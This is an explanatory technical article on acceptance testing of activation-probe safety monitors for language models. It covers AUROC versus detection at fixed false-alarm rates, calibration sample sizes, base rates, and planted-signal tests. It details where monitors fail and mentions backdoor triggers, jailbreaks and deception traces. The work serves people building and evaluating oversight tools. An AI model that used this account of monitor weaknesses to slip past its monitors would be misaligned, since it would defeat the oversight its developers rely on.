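# Acceptance testing of activation-based safety monitors: synthetic tests and measured detection on real models

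## Activation monitors and what an acceptance test has to show

An activation monitor is a safety device for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. While a model handles a request, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. The monitor reads some of them and raises an alarm when they look like the ones that accompany unsafe behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. Text monitors can be accurate, but running a second model over everything the first one reads and writes adds to the cost. An activation monitor reuses computation the first model has already done. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put monitors of this kind into its Gemini models.

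An activation monitor that takes little compute is still useful only if it raises an alarm when it should and rarely does otherwise. An acceptance test checks this before anyone depends on the monitor. The results are easy to misread, partly because quite different tests go by the same name.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that steals passwords. The model splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a trained model, activations carry a good deal of information about what the text means, often in a form simple enough for a very small classifier to detect.

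That small classifier is the probe. A developer runs labelled examples of safe and unsafe text through the model, saves the activations and fits the classifier to them. Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe the baseline as logistic regression on the activations of one layer (*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*). Developers choose the layer largely by trial and error. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B for detecting high-stakes conversations (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*). Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of their model.

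A linear probe gives token $j$ the score

$$s_j = w^\top x_j + b,$$

where $x_j$ is the token's activation, $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length and $b$ is a learned constant. In plain terms: multiply each number in the activation by its weight, add up the products, and add the constant. A logistic function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, usually squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

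A monitor scores many tokens in a request but has to give one verdict, so it must combine the scores. It can take their mean, take the maximum, or use only the last token's score. Ten high-scoring tokens in a document of ten thousand barely change the mean. With the maximum, one odd token in a long harmless document is enough for a false alarm. The last token works only if the model's activations at that point reflect the whole request. The evidence on which rule is best is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues found the last token consistently poor and the mean among the best, while Tillman and Mossing, working on other tasks and averaging rescaled activations, found the mean substantially worse than the last token. The best rule probably depends on where in the text the revealing part appears. The rule is part of the monitor, so testing a probe with one rule doesn't establish how well it works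 with another.

The monitor then compares the combined score with a threshold, and some monitors do this at every token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam. It uses a small recurrent network, which carries information from token to token, instead of a linear probe. The paper plots the score over 19 consecutive tokens of one harmful request. The score starts near zero, rises as the request unfolds, and triggers the alarm when it first exceeds the threshold.

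Finally, the system takes an action, such as refusing, halting an agent mid-task or calling in a person. It may also pass doubtful cases to a text monitor, an arrangement called a cascade. Kramár and colleagues trust their probe when its score is very high or very low and call a language model for scores in between. They report fewer missed attacks than with the language model alone, although they call it less than a tenth of the time.

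A linear probe needs little computation because, for each token, it does one multiplication per number in the activation, or a few thousand in all, whereas a text monitor with four billion parameters does billions. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared a probe with Qwen3Guard, a text monitor of that size, and put the text monitor's added computation at about 760,000 times the probe's. The saving depends on the probe reading activations from the model that is already doing the work. If an operator has to replay the conversation through another model to get activations, most of the saving is lost. Tillman and Mossing also point out that a probe may need many labelled examples before it can be used, while a text monitor can often start from a written instruction.

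### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

In a hypothetical example, a tester runs a monitor on 100 safe cases and 20 unsafe ones. The monitor produces only four score values to make the counting easier, although real monitors produce a continuous range.

| Score | Safe cases with this score | Unsafe cases with this score | Detection rate with the threshold here | False-alarm rate with the threshold here |
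|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 8 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 15 | 7 | 95% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

If the threshold is 0.7, any score of 0.7 or more raises an alarm. The monitor then flags 12 of the 20 unsafe cases, a detection rate of 60%, and 5 of the 100 safe cases, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Together, these two rates are the monitor's operating point. Lowering the threshold to 0.4, without changing the probe, raises the detection rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 20%.

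Researchers often report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It has a simple meaning. Draw one unsafe case and one safe case at random; the AUROC is the probability that the unsafe one has the higher score, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-),$$

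where $S^+$ is the score of the unsafe case and $S^-$ that of the safe one. The table contains 20 × 100 = 2,000 such pairs. Each of the four unsafe cases at 0.9 beats 99 safe cases and ties with one, and so on down the rows, for a total of 1,826.5 and an AUROC of 0.91. A coin toss would get 0.5.

An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of safe cases would catch four out of 20 unsafe cases with this monitor, even though it sounds good. The formula contains no threshold and averages over all the pairs, most of which involve ordinary safe cases that are easy to tell from an attack. The operator's threshold depends on the few safe cases that score highest.

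Real monitors can also have a high AUROC but poor detection at a low false-alarm rate. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on their test data it caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best text monitor caught 55%, so the problem isn't limited to probes. Gao found a starker case with AgentDojo, a set of tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data that an agent reads. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual runs, but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 unsafe cases. AUROC and detection can even move in opposite directions. In an exploratory experiment on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically for the low-false-alarm range. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while detection rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms.

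An operating point also needs an alarm unit, the item that counts as one alarm when flagged. Alfano and colleagues report that their monitor detects 93.1% of harmful chunks, where a chunk is one request, action or explanation within a longer run. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless traces, where a trace is the whole run. Both are sensible measures, but the percentages have different denominators.

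### How an acceptance test differs from a benchmark

The term "acceptance testing" comes from engineering. An IEEE standard, quoted in Vector's *Glossary*, defines it as formal testing to determine whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria, so that the customer can decide whether to accept it. IEEE's *Acceptance Testing* distinguishes acceptance tests, which check whether the delivered system does its job under the conditions in which it will be used, from tests of internal correctness.

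An acceptance test for an activation monitor starts with a stated use, which covers the model, the unsafe behaviour, what happens after an alarm, and how many false alarms the people who receive them can tolerate. The tester then writes down a pass criterion before seeing any results, such as a detection rate of at least 80% with false alarms on no more than 5% of safe tasks. It must also be possible for the monitor to fail. A test doesn't count as an acceptance test if the tester would respond to a bad result by choosing a new threshold and scoring the same cases again.

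A benchmark has to show less than an acceptance test. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST drafted guidance on benchmark evaluations of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the process in three stages: define objectives and select benchmarks, run the evaluation, then analyse and report. The final report may well show that one monitor beats another when neither is good enough for a particular job.

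In Gao's test on the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues, a simple text classifier, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, caught 38% of the high-stakes inputs. Adding activations raised that to 64%. This is a clear improvement on a benchmark, but the combined monitor failed Gao's acceptance test because Gao had fixed a minimum of 80% before working out the operating points. The 80% minimum is debatable, and Gao does not present it as a universal standard. The test was also retrospective, because earlier results on the same data were already known.

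### Two things called "synthetic"

People who say they have tested a monitor on synthetic data may mean either of two things, which have little in common.

A synthetic test may use constructed activations, which a program either generates from scratch or makes by adding a known signal to real activations. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) added a signal to real activations. They took a fixed random vector, gave it a plus or minus sign at random, and added it to the activations of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, two thirds of the way up its layers, at the token where the model gives its answer. The monitor, a set of small trainable additions to the model that switch on after the conversation ends, had to report the sign. The monitors succeeded, and they must have got the answer from the activations because the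 visible text didn't reveal it.

They may instead mean example prompts or responses that a person or another model wrote. In that case, the activations are real and only the text is made up. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which first invented high-stakes and low-stakes situations and then wrote messages to fit them, in varying tones, lengths and languages.

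In a live-model test, the monitored model produces the behaviour itself, as when Guan and colleagues scored responses that Qwen2.5-32B had generated. The timing of the computation matters little. Oldfield and colleagues got nearly identical results from a live run and from replaying its exact tokens through the same model later. A recorded run therefore still provides live-model evidence if it came from the monitored model, but not if it came from a different one, however realistic it looks, because the monitored model is then only processing a record of another model's misconduct. Some collections include both kinds of recording. Alfano and colleagues, for example, passed all their recorded traces through Beam to get activations, including traces that other models had generated.

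### Four questions

These tests answer different questions: whether the machinery works, whether the information is present in the activations, whether the monitor adds anything to reading the text, and whether the alarm works at a false-alarm rate the operator can afford. (Gao builds a formal ladder of claims on similar distinctions.)

Oldfield and colleagues use a mechanism test, in which the tester injects a random vector and so knows the right answer by construction. A failure would be very informative, since a monitor that misses a deliberately planted signal has something wrong with its layer, its tokens or its training. A pass is much less informative, because nobody knows in advance whether deception or sabotage leaves a trace nearly as clean as an injected vector.

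To learn whether the information is present, the tester needs real activations from labelled cases that the probe has not seen. AUROC is a reasonable measure here because it shows whether unsafe cases tend to score higher, but it doesn't show what the probe has picked up. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for examples, the examples relied on particular words to convey how high the stakes were, and the researchers had to filter for this. A probe that has learned such words can separate the classes, but only in a way that a simple word count could match.

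In principle, activations add nothing to the text that the model has read, because they follow from it. A perfect reader with the same text and unlimited computing power could do without them. Gao states this as $I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$, meaning that once everything observable $O$ is known, the activations $A$ carry no further information about the outcome $Y$. Real text monitors are not perfect readers, and whether a probe outperforms one depends heavily on the monitor. Guan and colleagues found that the specialised Qwen3Guard outperformed their best probe, with an AUROC of 0.996 against 0.982. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a text monitor running on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also reports that a probe outperformed every text monitor it tried, on three open-weight agents at a 1% false-alarm rate, though each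 threshold was set on the same safe steps used for scoring.

Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors on activations from altered versions of a conversation, with the wording or formatting changed, and had them predict what the model had done in the original. The monitors kept most of their performance. Using the original activations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best altered version, although the advantage was often larger on cases where rewording the request changed the model's behaviour. Much of the information these monitors use therefore seems to be available from any reading of the same content. That need not be a problem for a probe meant to save money, but it matters a great deal for one meant to detect information that the text conceals.

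Whether the alarm works in use depends on its threshold, which the developer sets using a calibration set of cases kept apart for that purpose. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) finds a single calibrated threshold simple and effective, but warns that the monitor is only as good as its signal. The threshold can also give a different false-alarm rate on new cases. Guan and colleagues set one for their mean-pooled probe to give 5% false alarms, but it gave 19% on the test responses. The probe's detection rate was 98.6%, against 96.8% for Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3Guard gave only 5.6% false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 19% would be far too high for a monitor that blocks users, but it might be acceptable for one that only picks out conversations for a text monitor to read. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that rates of 20% to 40% can be tolerable in such a first filter.

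## What can be calculated before any test is run

Arithmetic can settle some questions about a monitor before anyone runs it, and can show that a planned test would be inconclusive however good the monitor is. The mathematics needs little more than school probability, but the assumptions deserve more suspicion, especially the assumptions that cases are independent and that test cases resemble those the monitor will be used on.

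### From AUROC to an operating point

The simplest useful model of a monitor assumes that scores of safe cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that scores of unsafe cases follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from the safe distribution falls below $x$.

Now draw one unsafe score and one safe score. Their difference is also normal, with mean $d$ and variance 2 (the two variances add), so the unsafe score is the higher one with probability

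$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold has to sit at $z$, the point that a fraction $\alpha$ of safe scores exceed. The monitor catches the unsafe scores above that point:

$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi(d - z).$$

A monitor with $d = 2.5$ has an AUROC of $\Phi(1.77)$, or 0.96, but its detection rate depends on the false-alarm rate allowed. At 5% false alarms, $z$ is 1.645 and detection is $\Phi(0.855)$, or 80%. At 1%, $z$ is 2.326 and detection falls to 57%. At 0.1%, $z$ is 3.090 and detection falls to 28%.

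| Distance $d$ | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 44% | 20% | 6% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 80% | 57% | 28% |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 3.5 | 0.99 | 97% | 88% | 66% |

An operator who wants 80% detection at 0.1% false alarms needs a $d$ of about 3.9, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.997. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 would fall short of this target, although both values look good in a table of results.

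The formulas assume that safe and unsafe scores have the same spread, and they can be badly wrong when the spreads differ. If unsafe scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the AUROC becomes $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$ and the detection rate becomes $\Phi((\mu - z)/\sigma)$. With $\mu$ chosen to keep the AUROC at 0.96, the monitor catches 67% of unsafe cases at 0.1% false alarms when unsafe scores are spread twice as widely as safe ones, but only 1% when they are spread half as widely.

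So an AUROC doesn't determine an operating point, even roughly. Ray (2026) concludes in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a requirement for a monitor has to name the operating point, for example at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks. The online post *PSA* gives an example from research on privacy attacks. One attack reliably extracts a secret about one person in 1,000 and guesses about everybody else, while another does slightly better than chance on everyone. The two can have the same AUROC, although only the first is a serious attack. The post recommends that alignment researchers report detection at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

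The two-normal model is good for rough planning but a poor substitute for measurement, because the result at a strict threshold depends on the extreme tail of the safe scores, where real scores are least likely to follow a normal distribution. Gao uses only observed scores and does not extrapolate the tail.

### Repeated chances to raise an alarm

An agent that works through a task in ten steps gives a step-by-step monitor ten chances to raise a false alarm. Let $p$ be the false-alarm rate per step, and consider a safe run of $n$ steps. If alarms on different steps are independent, the monitor stays silent throughout with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the false-alarm rate for the run is

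$$R = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A rate of 5% per step becomes 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty.

Steps in one run are rarely independent, though. They share a user, a task and most of their text, and an odd phrase that triggers the monitor once may well trigger it again. Without independence, only bounds are available. The run's rate is at least $p$, because an alarm on the first step alone is enough to flag the run. It is at most $np$, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities:

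$$p \le R \le \min(1, np).$$

The run's alarm rate equals $p$ if all steps alarm together or not at all, and $np$ (as long as $np$ is at most 1) if no two steps ever alarm in the same run. For ten steps at 5%, it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Gao points out that more step-level data won't narrow this range, because the step-level rate doesn't measure how alarms cluster within runs.

A tester can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over ten steps, however false alarms at different steps depend on one another, by limiting the rate at each step to 0.5%. In the two-normal model with $d = 2.5$, this limit cuts detection on a single unsafe step from 80% to 47%. Much of that loss is unnecessary if false alarms cluster.

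It is usually better to score each calibration run by its most suspicious step and set the threshold on those scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* uses an equivalent rule in which an alarm on any step flags the whole sequence, and a safe sequence counts as one false alarm however many of its steps cross the threshold. The scores already reflect the dependence between steps, so nobody has to model it. The drawback is that a ten-step run counts as one case instead of ten. The same method applies to a monitor that checks its threshold at every token, which may have thousands of chances to raise an alarm on one request. If a system can retry a failed task, the retries may belong in the same unit too; Gao treats ten attempts at one task this way.

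Misses can also compound. Ray considers a gate that has to approve each action of an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. If the gate misses each unsafe action with probability $\beta$, independently, then at least one of $H$ unsafe actions gets through with probability $1-(1-\beta)^H$. A longer run of misbehaviour therefore makes the monitor's job harder if each step is an irreversible payment, but easier if one alarm is enough to stop the run before serious harm, because each unsafe step is another chance to catch it.

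### How many safe cases a threshold needs

If a threshold is set at the lowest value that keeps false alarms on a sample of safe cases within a limit, its true false-alarm rate will exceed that limit about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method with a 5% limit on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 cases, about half of them safe. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better.

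The remedy is to aim for a false-alarm rate below $\alpha$, by a margin that can be calculated. The tester collects $m$ safe units (runs, requests or whatever the alarm unit is) and sorts their scores from highest to lowest. The monitor then raises an alarm on a new unit only if its score is above $T_r$, the $r$-th highest of these scores. The true false-alarm rate $q$ is the share of all safe units, including future ones, that score above $T_r$. The tester can't observe $q$, but can calculate the probability that it exceeds $\alpha$.

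Let $t$ be the score that exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of safe units exceed. Then $q$ is too high when $T_r$ lies below $t$, which happens when fewer than $r$ of the $m$ calibration units scored above $t$. Each unit does so with probability $\alpha$, so the number that do has a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr(q > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{m-j}.$$

The tester chooses the largest $r$ for which this is no more than $\delta$, the accepted risk of certifying a bad threshold. A common choice for $\delta$ is 5%.

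The most cautious choice is $r = 1$, which puts the threshold at the highest safe score. The sum then has a single term, $(1-\alpha)^m$, the probability that no calibration unit landed in the top fraction $\alpha$. If even this exceeds $\delta$, no other rank will do. Requiring $(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta$ and taking logarithms gives the smallest usable calibration set:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

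| False-alarm limit $\alpha$ | Independent safe units needed ($\delta$ = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

(Anyone checking these against Tong and colleagues should know that two of their worked examples have $\alpha$ and $\delta$ the wrong way round. Their own formula gives 29 for a 10% limit, where they print 45.)

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) has the same minimum and adds that it applies even when the score separates the two classes perfectly, so even a perfect probe needs 59 safe units.

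Testing with the minimum number of units also lowers detection. With 59 units, the threshold is the highest safe score, and its true false-alarm rate averages 1 in 60, well below the 5% the operator accepts. In the two-normal model with $d = 2.5$, detection is about 65% at that average rate, compared with 80% at a 5% rate. With 100 units, the tester can use the second-highest score. With 372, the size of one of Gao's calibration sets, the tester can use the twelfth-highest, which raises the average false-alarm rate to 3.2% and detection to about 74%.

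*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* also describes a method that needs fewer cases but gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average, over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. For a limit $\alpha$ it requires at least $1/(n+1) \le \alpha$, so 19 safe units are enough for 5%. But if the threshold is the highest of 19 safe scores, the true rate exceeds 5% with probability $0.95^{19}$, or 38%. An acceptance test normally has one calibration set and leads to one decision, so the stronger guarantee seems the right one to require.

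The derivation above assumes that no two scores are equal. Real scores do tie, because of rounding or because a logistic function pushes many of them close to 1. The bound still holds if the monitor raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold, since ties can then only lower the false-alarm rate. The proof in *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) shows that the bound is exact for continuous scores and conservative otherwise.

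The hypothetical monitor with only four score values shows how the strict rule can reduce detection. The second-highest score among its 100 safe cases is 0.7, shared by four of them, so under the strict rule only scores of 0.9 raise an alarm, and the monitor catches 20% of unsafe cases. Raising alarms at 0.7 as well would increase detection to 60%, but five safe cases would then trigger alarms, and the tester couldn't rule out a true false-alarm rate of about 10%.

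When there are too few safe units for any rank to pass, the tester should abstain and report that the data can't certify a threshold. Software typically represents this as an infinite threshold. A monitor with an infinite threshold never raises an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is 0% on any test set, and somebody may report that as a success. Gao abstained in one setting with 23 independent safe units, which were too few even for a 10% limit. The tester can collect more units, or accept a higher limit or less confidence, but should do so before looking at the test results.

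The same thing happens in reverse when a tester calibrates on unsafe cases to limit misses. Ray used a version of the on-average method to set thresholds for 23 language-model judges, aiming for at most 5% misses, and every threshold came out as "block everything". Each calibration used half of Ray's 35 unsafe items, which is fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% limit, so the result would have been the same however accurate the judges were.

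All these figures assume that calibration units are independent draws from the same population as the units the monitor will be run on, so 59 rewordings of one conversation do not count as 59 units. The guarantee covers safe use as a whole, so one group of users could still get far more false alarms than another. It no longer holds if the model or its traffic changes.

### How many unsafe cases the detection rate needs

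A certified threshold does not measure detection, so the tester also needs unsafe cases. Suppose a monitor catches 16 out of 20. The observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count. The exact binomial version excludes any rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low.

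| Unsafe cases caught | Observed detection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |

A pass criterion of "at least 80% detection" is ambiguous. It may mean that the monitor has to catch 80% of the test cases, or that the tester has to show with 95% confidence that the true detection rate is at least 80%. The second is much more demanding. A monitor with a true rate of 80% would catch 14 unsafe cases in a row with probability $0.8^{14}$, or 4.4%, so 14 cases are enough if the monitor misses none. If it misses one, the tester needs 22 cases in total, and if it misses two, 30.

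Good monitors often fail small tests of this kind. A monitor that catches 90% of unsafe cases would catch all 14 in a test only 23% of the time. With 100 unsafe cases, the tester can allow up to 13 misses at the same confidence, and that monitor would pass 88% of the time.

If a monitor misses nothing at all, there is a convenient shortcut. Let the true miss rate be $p$. The probability of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, and the largest $p$ that keeps this at 5% or more is

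$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. No misses in 100 cases leaves a miss rate of up to 3% possible, and no misses in 20 leaves up to 14%. (The approximation gives 15%; it improves as $n$ grows.) This is the equation behind the 59 safe units, with misses in place of false alarms. Drug regulators have long relied on it: *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use when a trial has found no case of some side effect, and warns that finding none doesn't make a drug free of it. The bound is one-sided. Gao and others report two-sided intervals, for which the upper end is nearer 3.7 divided by $n$.

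The intervals account only for random sampling error. Calculating them this way assumes that the unsafe cases are an independent random sample of the misbehaviour the monitor will face, but nobody has a list of future misbehaviour to sample from. A hundred variants of one attack may give a narrow interval, but only around the detection rate for that attack.

### When unsafe runs are rare

The detection rate is measured on unsafe runs and the false-alarm rate on safe runs. The person answering the alarms wants to know what fraction of them are real, which also depends on how common unsafe runs are.

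Take 100,000 agent runs of which 10 are unsafe, and a monitor with 80% detection and 1% false alarms per run. It flags 8 of the unsafe runs and about 1,000 of the 99,990 safe ones. Of its 1,008 alarms, 8 are real, which is fewer than 1 in 100. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of runs are unsafe, the detection rate is $D$ and the false-alarm rate is $F$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

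On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

Axelsson (1999) described this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example was a small installation that produces a million log records a day, with two break-ins that each affect about ten records. Even if a detector caught every one of those records, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of them at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate here because almost all the records are safe. Axelsson also believed that a security officer who got mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

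For half the alarms in the agent example to be real, with detection still at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.008%. Certifying that rate with the order-statistic method would take about 37,000 independent safe runs. The monitor would also have to be much better. In the two-normal model, half the alarms from a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 would be real only at a threshold so high that it caught fewer than 2% of unsafe runs. The exact figure means little that far into the tail, but detection would clearly fall well below 80%.

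The calculation needs a value for $\pi$, and for most kinds of misbehaviour nobody knows it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting a model's unethical actions before it takes them, assumes 8%. That figure is an estimate of how often users make malicious requests, which the paper describes as only a proxy for how often models misbehave. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of unsafe cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. At the assumed 8%, a monitor that misses 25% of unsafe cases can meet that standard with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. If 1 run in 10,000 were unsafe instead, fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The rate of a model's own misconduct may be far lower than 8%. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of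 millions of runs, and that many of those came from deliberate tests. The number of alerts isn't the number of unsafe runs, since a monitor also misses some.

A monitor whose alarms are nearly all false can still be worth having. The monitor in the example flags 1,008 of 100,000 runs, including 8 of the 10 unsafe ones. If a second, more expensive check catches 90% of the unsafe runs it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, about 7 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, which a person can easily review. This assumes the two checks' errors are unrelated. If both tended to flag the same unusual but harmless runs, more false alarms would remain.

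### Why activations cannot hold more than the text

Gao's equation $I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$, which limits what activations can add to the text, can also be derived without an experiment. Here $O$ is everything the model has read so far, including its instructions, tool results and the tokens it has written. The activations are $A = f_\theta(O)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. Because $f_\theta$ is deterministic, $O$ determines $A$.

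For any alarm rule $h$ that reads activations, the rule $h(f_\theta(O))$ reads only text and raises the same alarms, because it runs the model on the text and then applies $h$. The best possible text monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe at every false-alarm rate. Ray proves the more general result that discarding or blurring information never improves the trade-off between misses and false blocks.

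But the best possible text monitor may contain a complete copy of the model it monitors, which an ordinary text monitor lacks. Suppose a developer has trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads a certain harmless-looking phrase. A reader without the weights would see nothing unusual in the phrase, while the model's activations may clearly distinguish it from other phrases. Similarly, the product of two large numbers contains no information beyond the numbers themselves, but it is still useful to someone who can't multiply.

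The practical case for probes is mostly that they need little extra computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that linear probes for detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no added computation. A detector made by retraining only the model's final layer outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. These results are consistent with the ceiling, which doesn't take computation into account.

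The argument requires that $O$ be complete. If the text monitor can't see the model's instructions or its private reasoning, the activations may well contain something it lacks, but the missing text would contain it too. Gao insists that anyone who reports an advantage for the probe say what was left out. The argument also requires that the activations come only from the text, a condition Oldfield and colleagues deliberately broke with their injected vector.

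## Tests on constructed activations

All of these calculations assume that the monitor computes what its designer intended, but it may have ordinary software faults. If it reads the wrong layer, or sends its alarms to an inbox nobody opens, no one sees an alarm, which is also what happens when the model behaves well. The easiest way to find such faults is a mechanism test with a planted signal, which requires no examples of real misbehaviour.

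### Planting a signal

The tester first needs background vectors to stand in for harmless traffic. Random numbers will do for the crudest checks, but activations recorded while the model handled safe requests are better. To each background vector $x$ the tester adds a direction $u$ (a vector of length 1) multiplied by a strength $s$:

$$x' = x + s\,u.$$

A linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ then gives the score

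$$w^\top x' + b = (w^\top x + b) + s\,w^\top u.$$

The score should rise by exactly $s\,w^\top u$, whatever the background. The tester can calculate this number beforehand and compare it with the change in the monitor's output, which is a stricter check than whether an alarm fired. Dividing the rise by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the scores on safe cases, gives $d = s\,w^\top u/\sigma$, the separation in the two-normal model.

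The choice of $u$ matters because almost any two directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, the cosine of the angle between $w$ and a random direction is typically about 1/64, so a signal in a random direction moves the score less than 2% as far as an equally strong signal along $w$. The simplest solution is to plant the signal along $w$. The tester can also plant it along a random direction and train a new probe to find it, much as Oldfield and colleagues did with their monitors. This also checks the training code, but the new probe isn't the one that will be deployed.

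*Steering Awareness* (2025) studies models trained to detect vectors added to their own activations. Detection rose sharply with the strength of the vector, as a calculation with normal distributions predicted. It also correlated above 0.9 with how closely the vector aligned with those used in training. The models detected almost none of the vectors that were equally large but pointed in other directions.

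When an alarm fails to fire, the tester has to find out whether the signal was present. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report changes to their own activations. Before interpreting a model's failure to report a change, the researchers trained a simple linear probe on the altered activations. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the probe was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and none of 200 probes trained on shuffled labels matched its margin over chance. The main analysis excluded any place in the model where the probe did little better than guessing, because a failure to report a change there would be uninformative. The researchers also ran the whole procedure on a model trained to report such changes, to confirm that it would detect successful reporting. An acceptance test could use both precautions, with a simple probe to confirm that the signal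 arrived and a monitor known to work to check the rest of the pipeline.

### Faults that a planted signal can expose

A monitor with several faults could still pass a test that adds one strong signal to every token, so each fault needs a test case designed for it.

| Fault | Constructed case | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer | Signal added at the layer the monitor should read | Score rises by exactly $s\,w^\top u$ |
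| Wrong token position | Signal added to one token | Only that token's score changes |
| Disconnected monitor | Strong signal added inside the running model | Alarm |
| Reversed sign | The same signal at $+s$ and then at $-s$ | Alarm at $+s$ only |
| Wrong pooling rule | Signal in one token out of 1,000 | The maximum rises in full, the mean by a thousandth as much |
| Mishandled tie | Threshold set equal to the case's own score | No alarm under a strict rule |
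| Alarm reaches nobody | Strong signal, with the alarm followed to its destination | The person on duty confirms it, or the agent stops |

Comparing scores exactly matters most for checking that the monitor reads the right layer. A change at one layer carries over into later ones, so a monitor that reads one layer too late may well still raise the alarm, but with the wrong score. This mistake is easy to make because some software counts layers from 0 and some from 1.

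Tests that feed vectors straight into the probe's code skip its connection to the model, which a software update can break. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes such a break in a benchmark for interpretability tools. The benchmark's code expected each layer of the model to return its activations inside a container, but a newer version of the model library returned them without one. The code crashed, which exposed the problem, but slightly different code could have kept running while reading only the first conversation in each batch.

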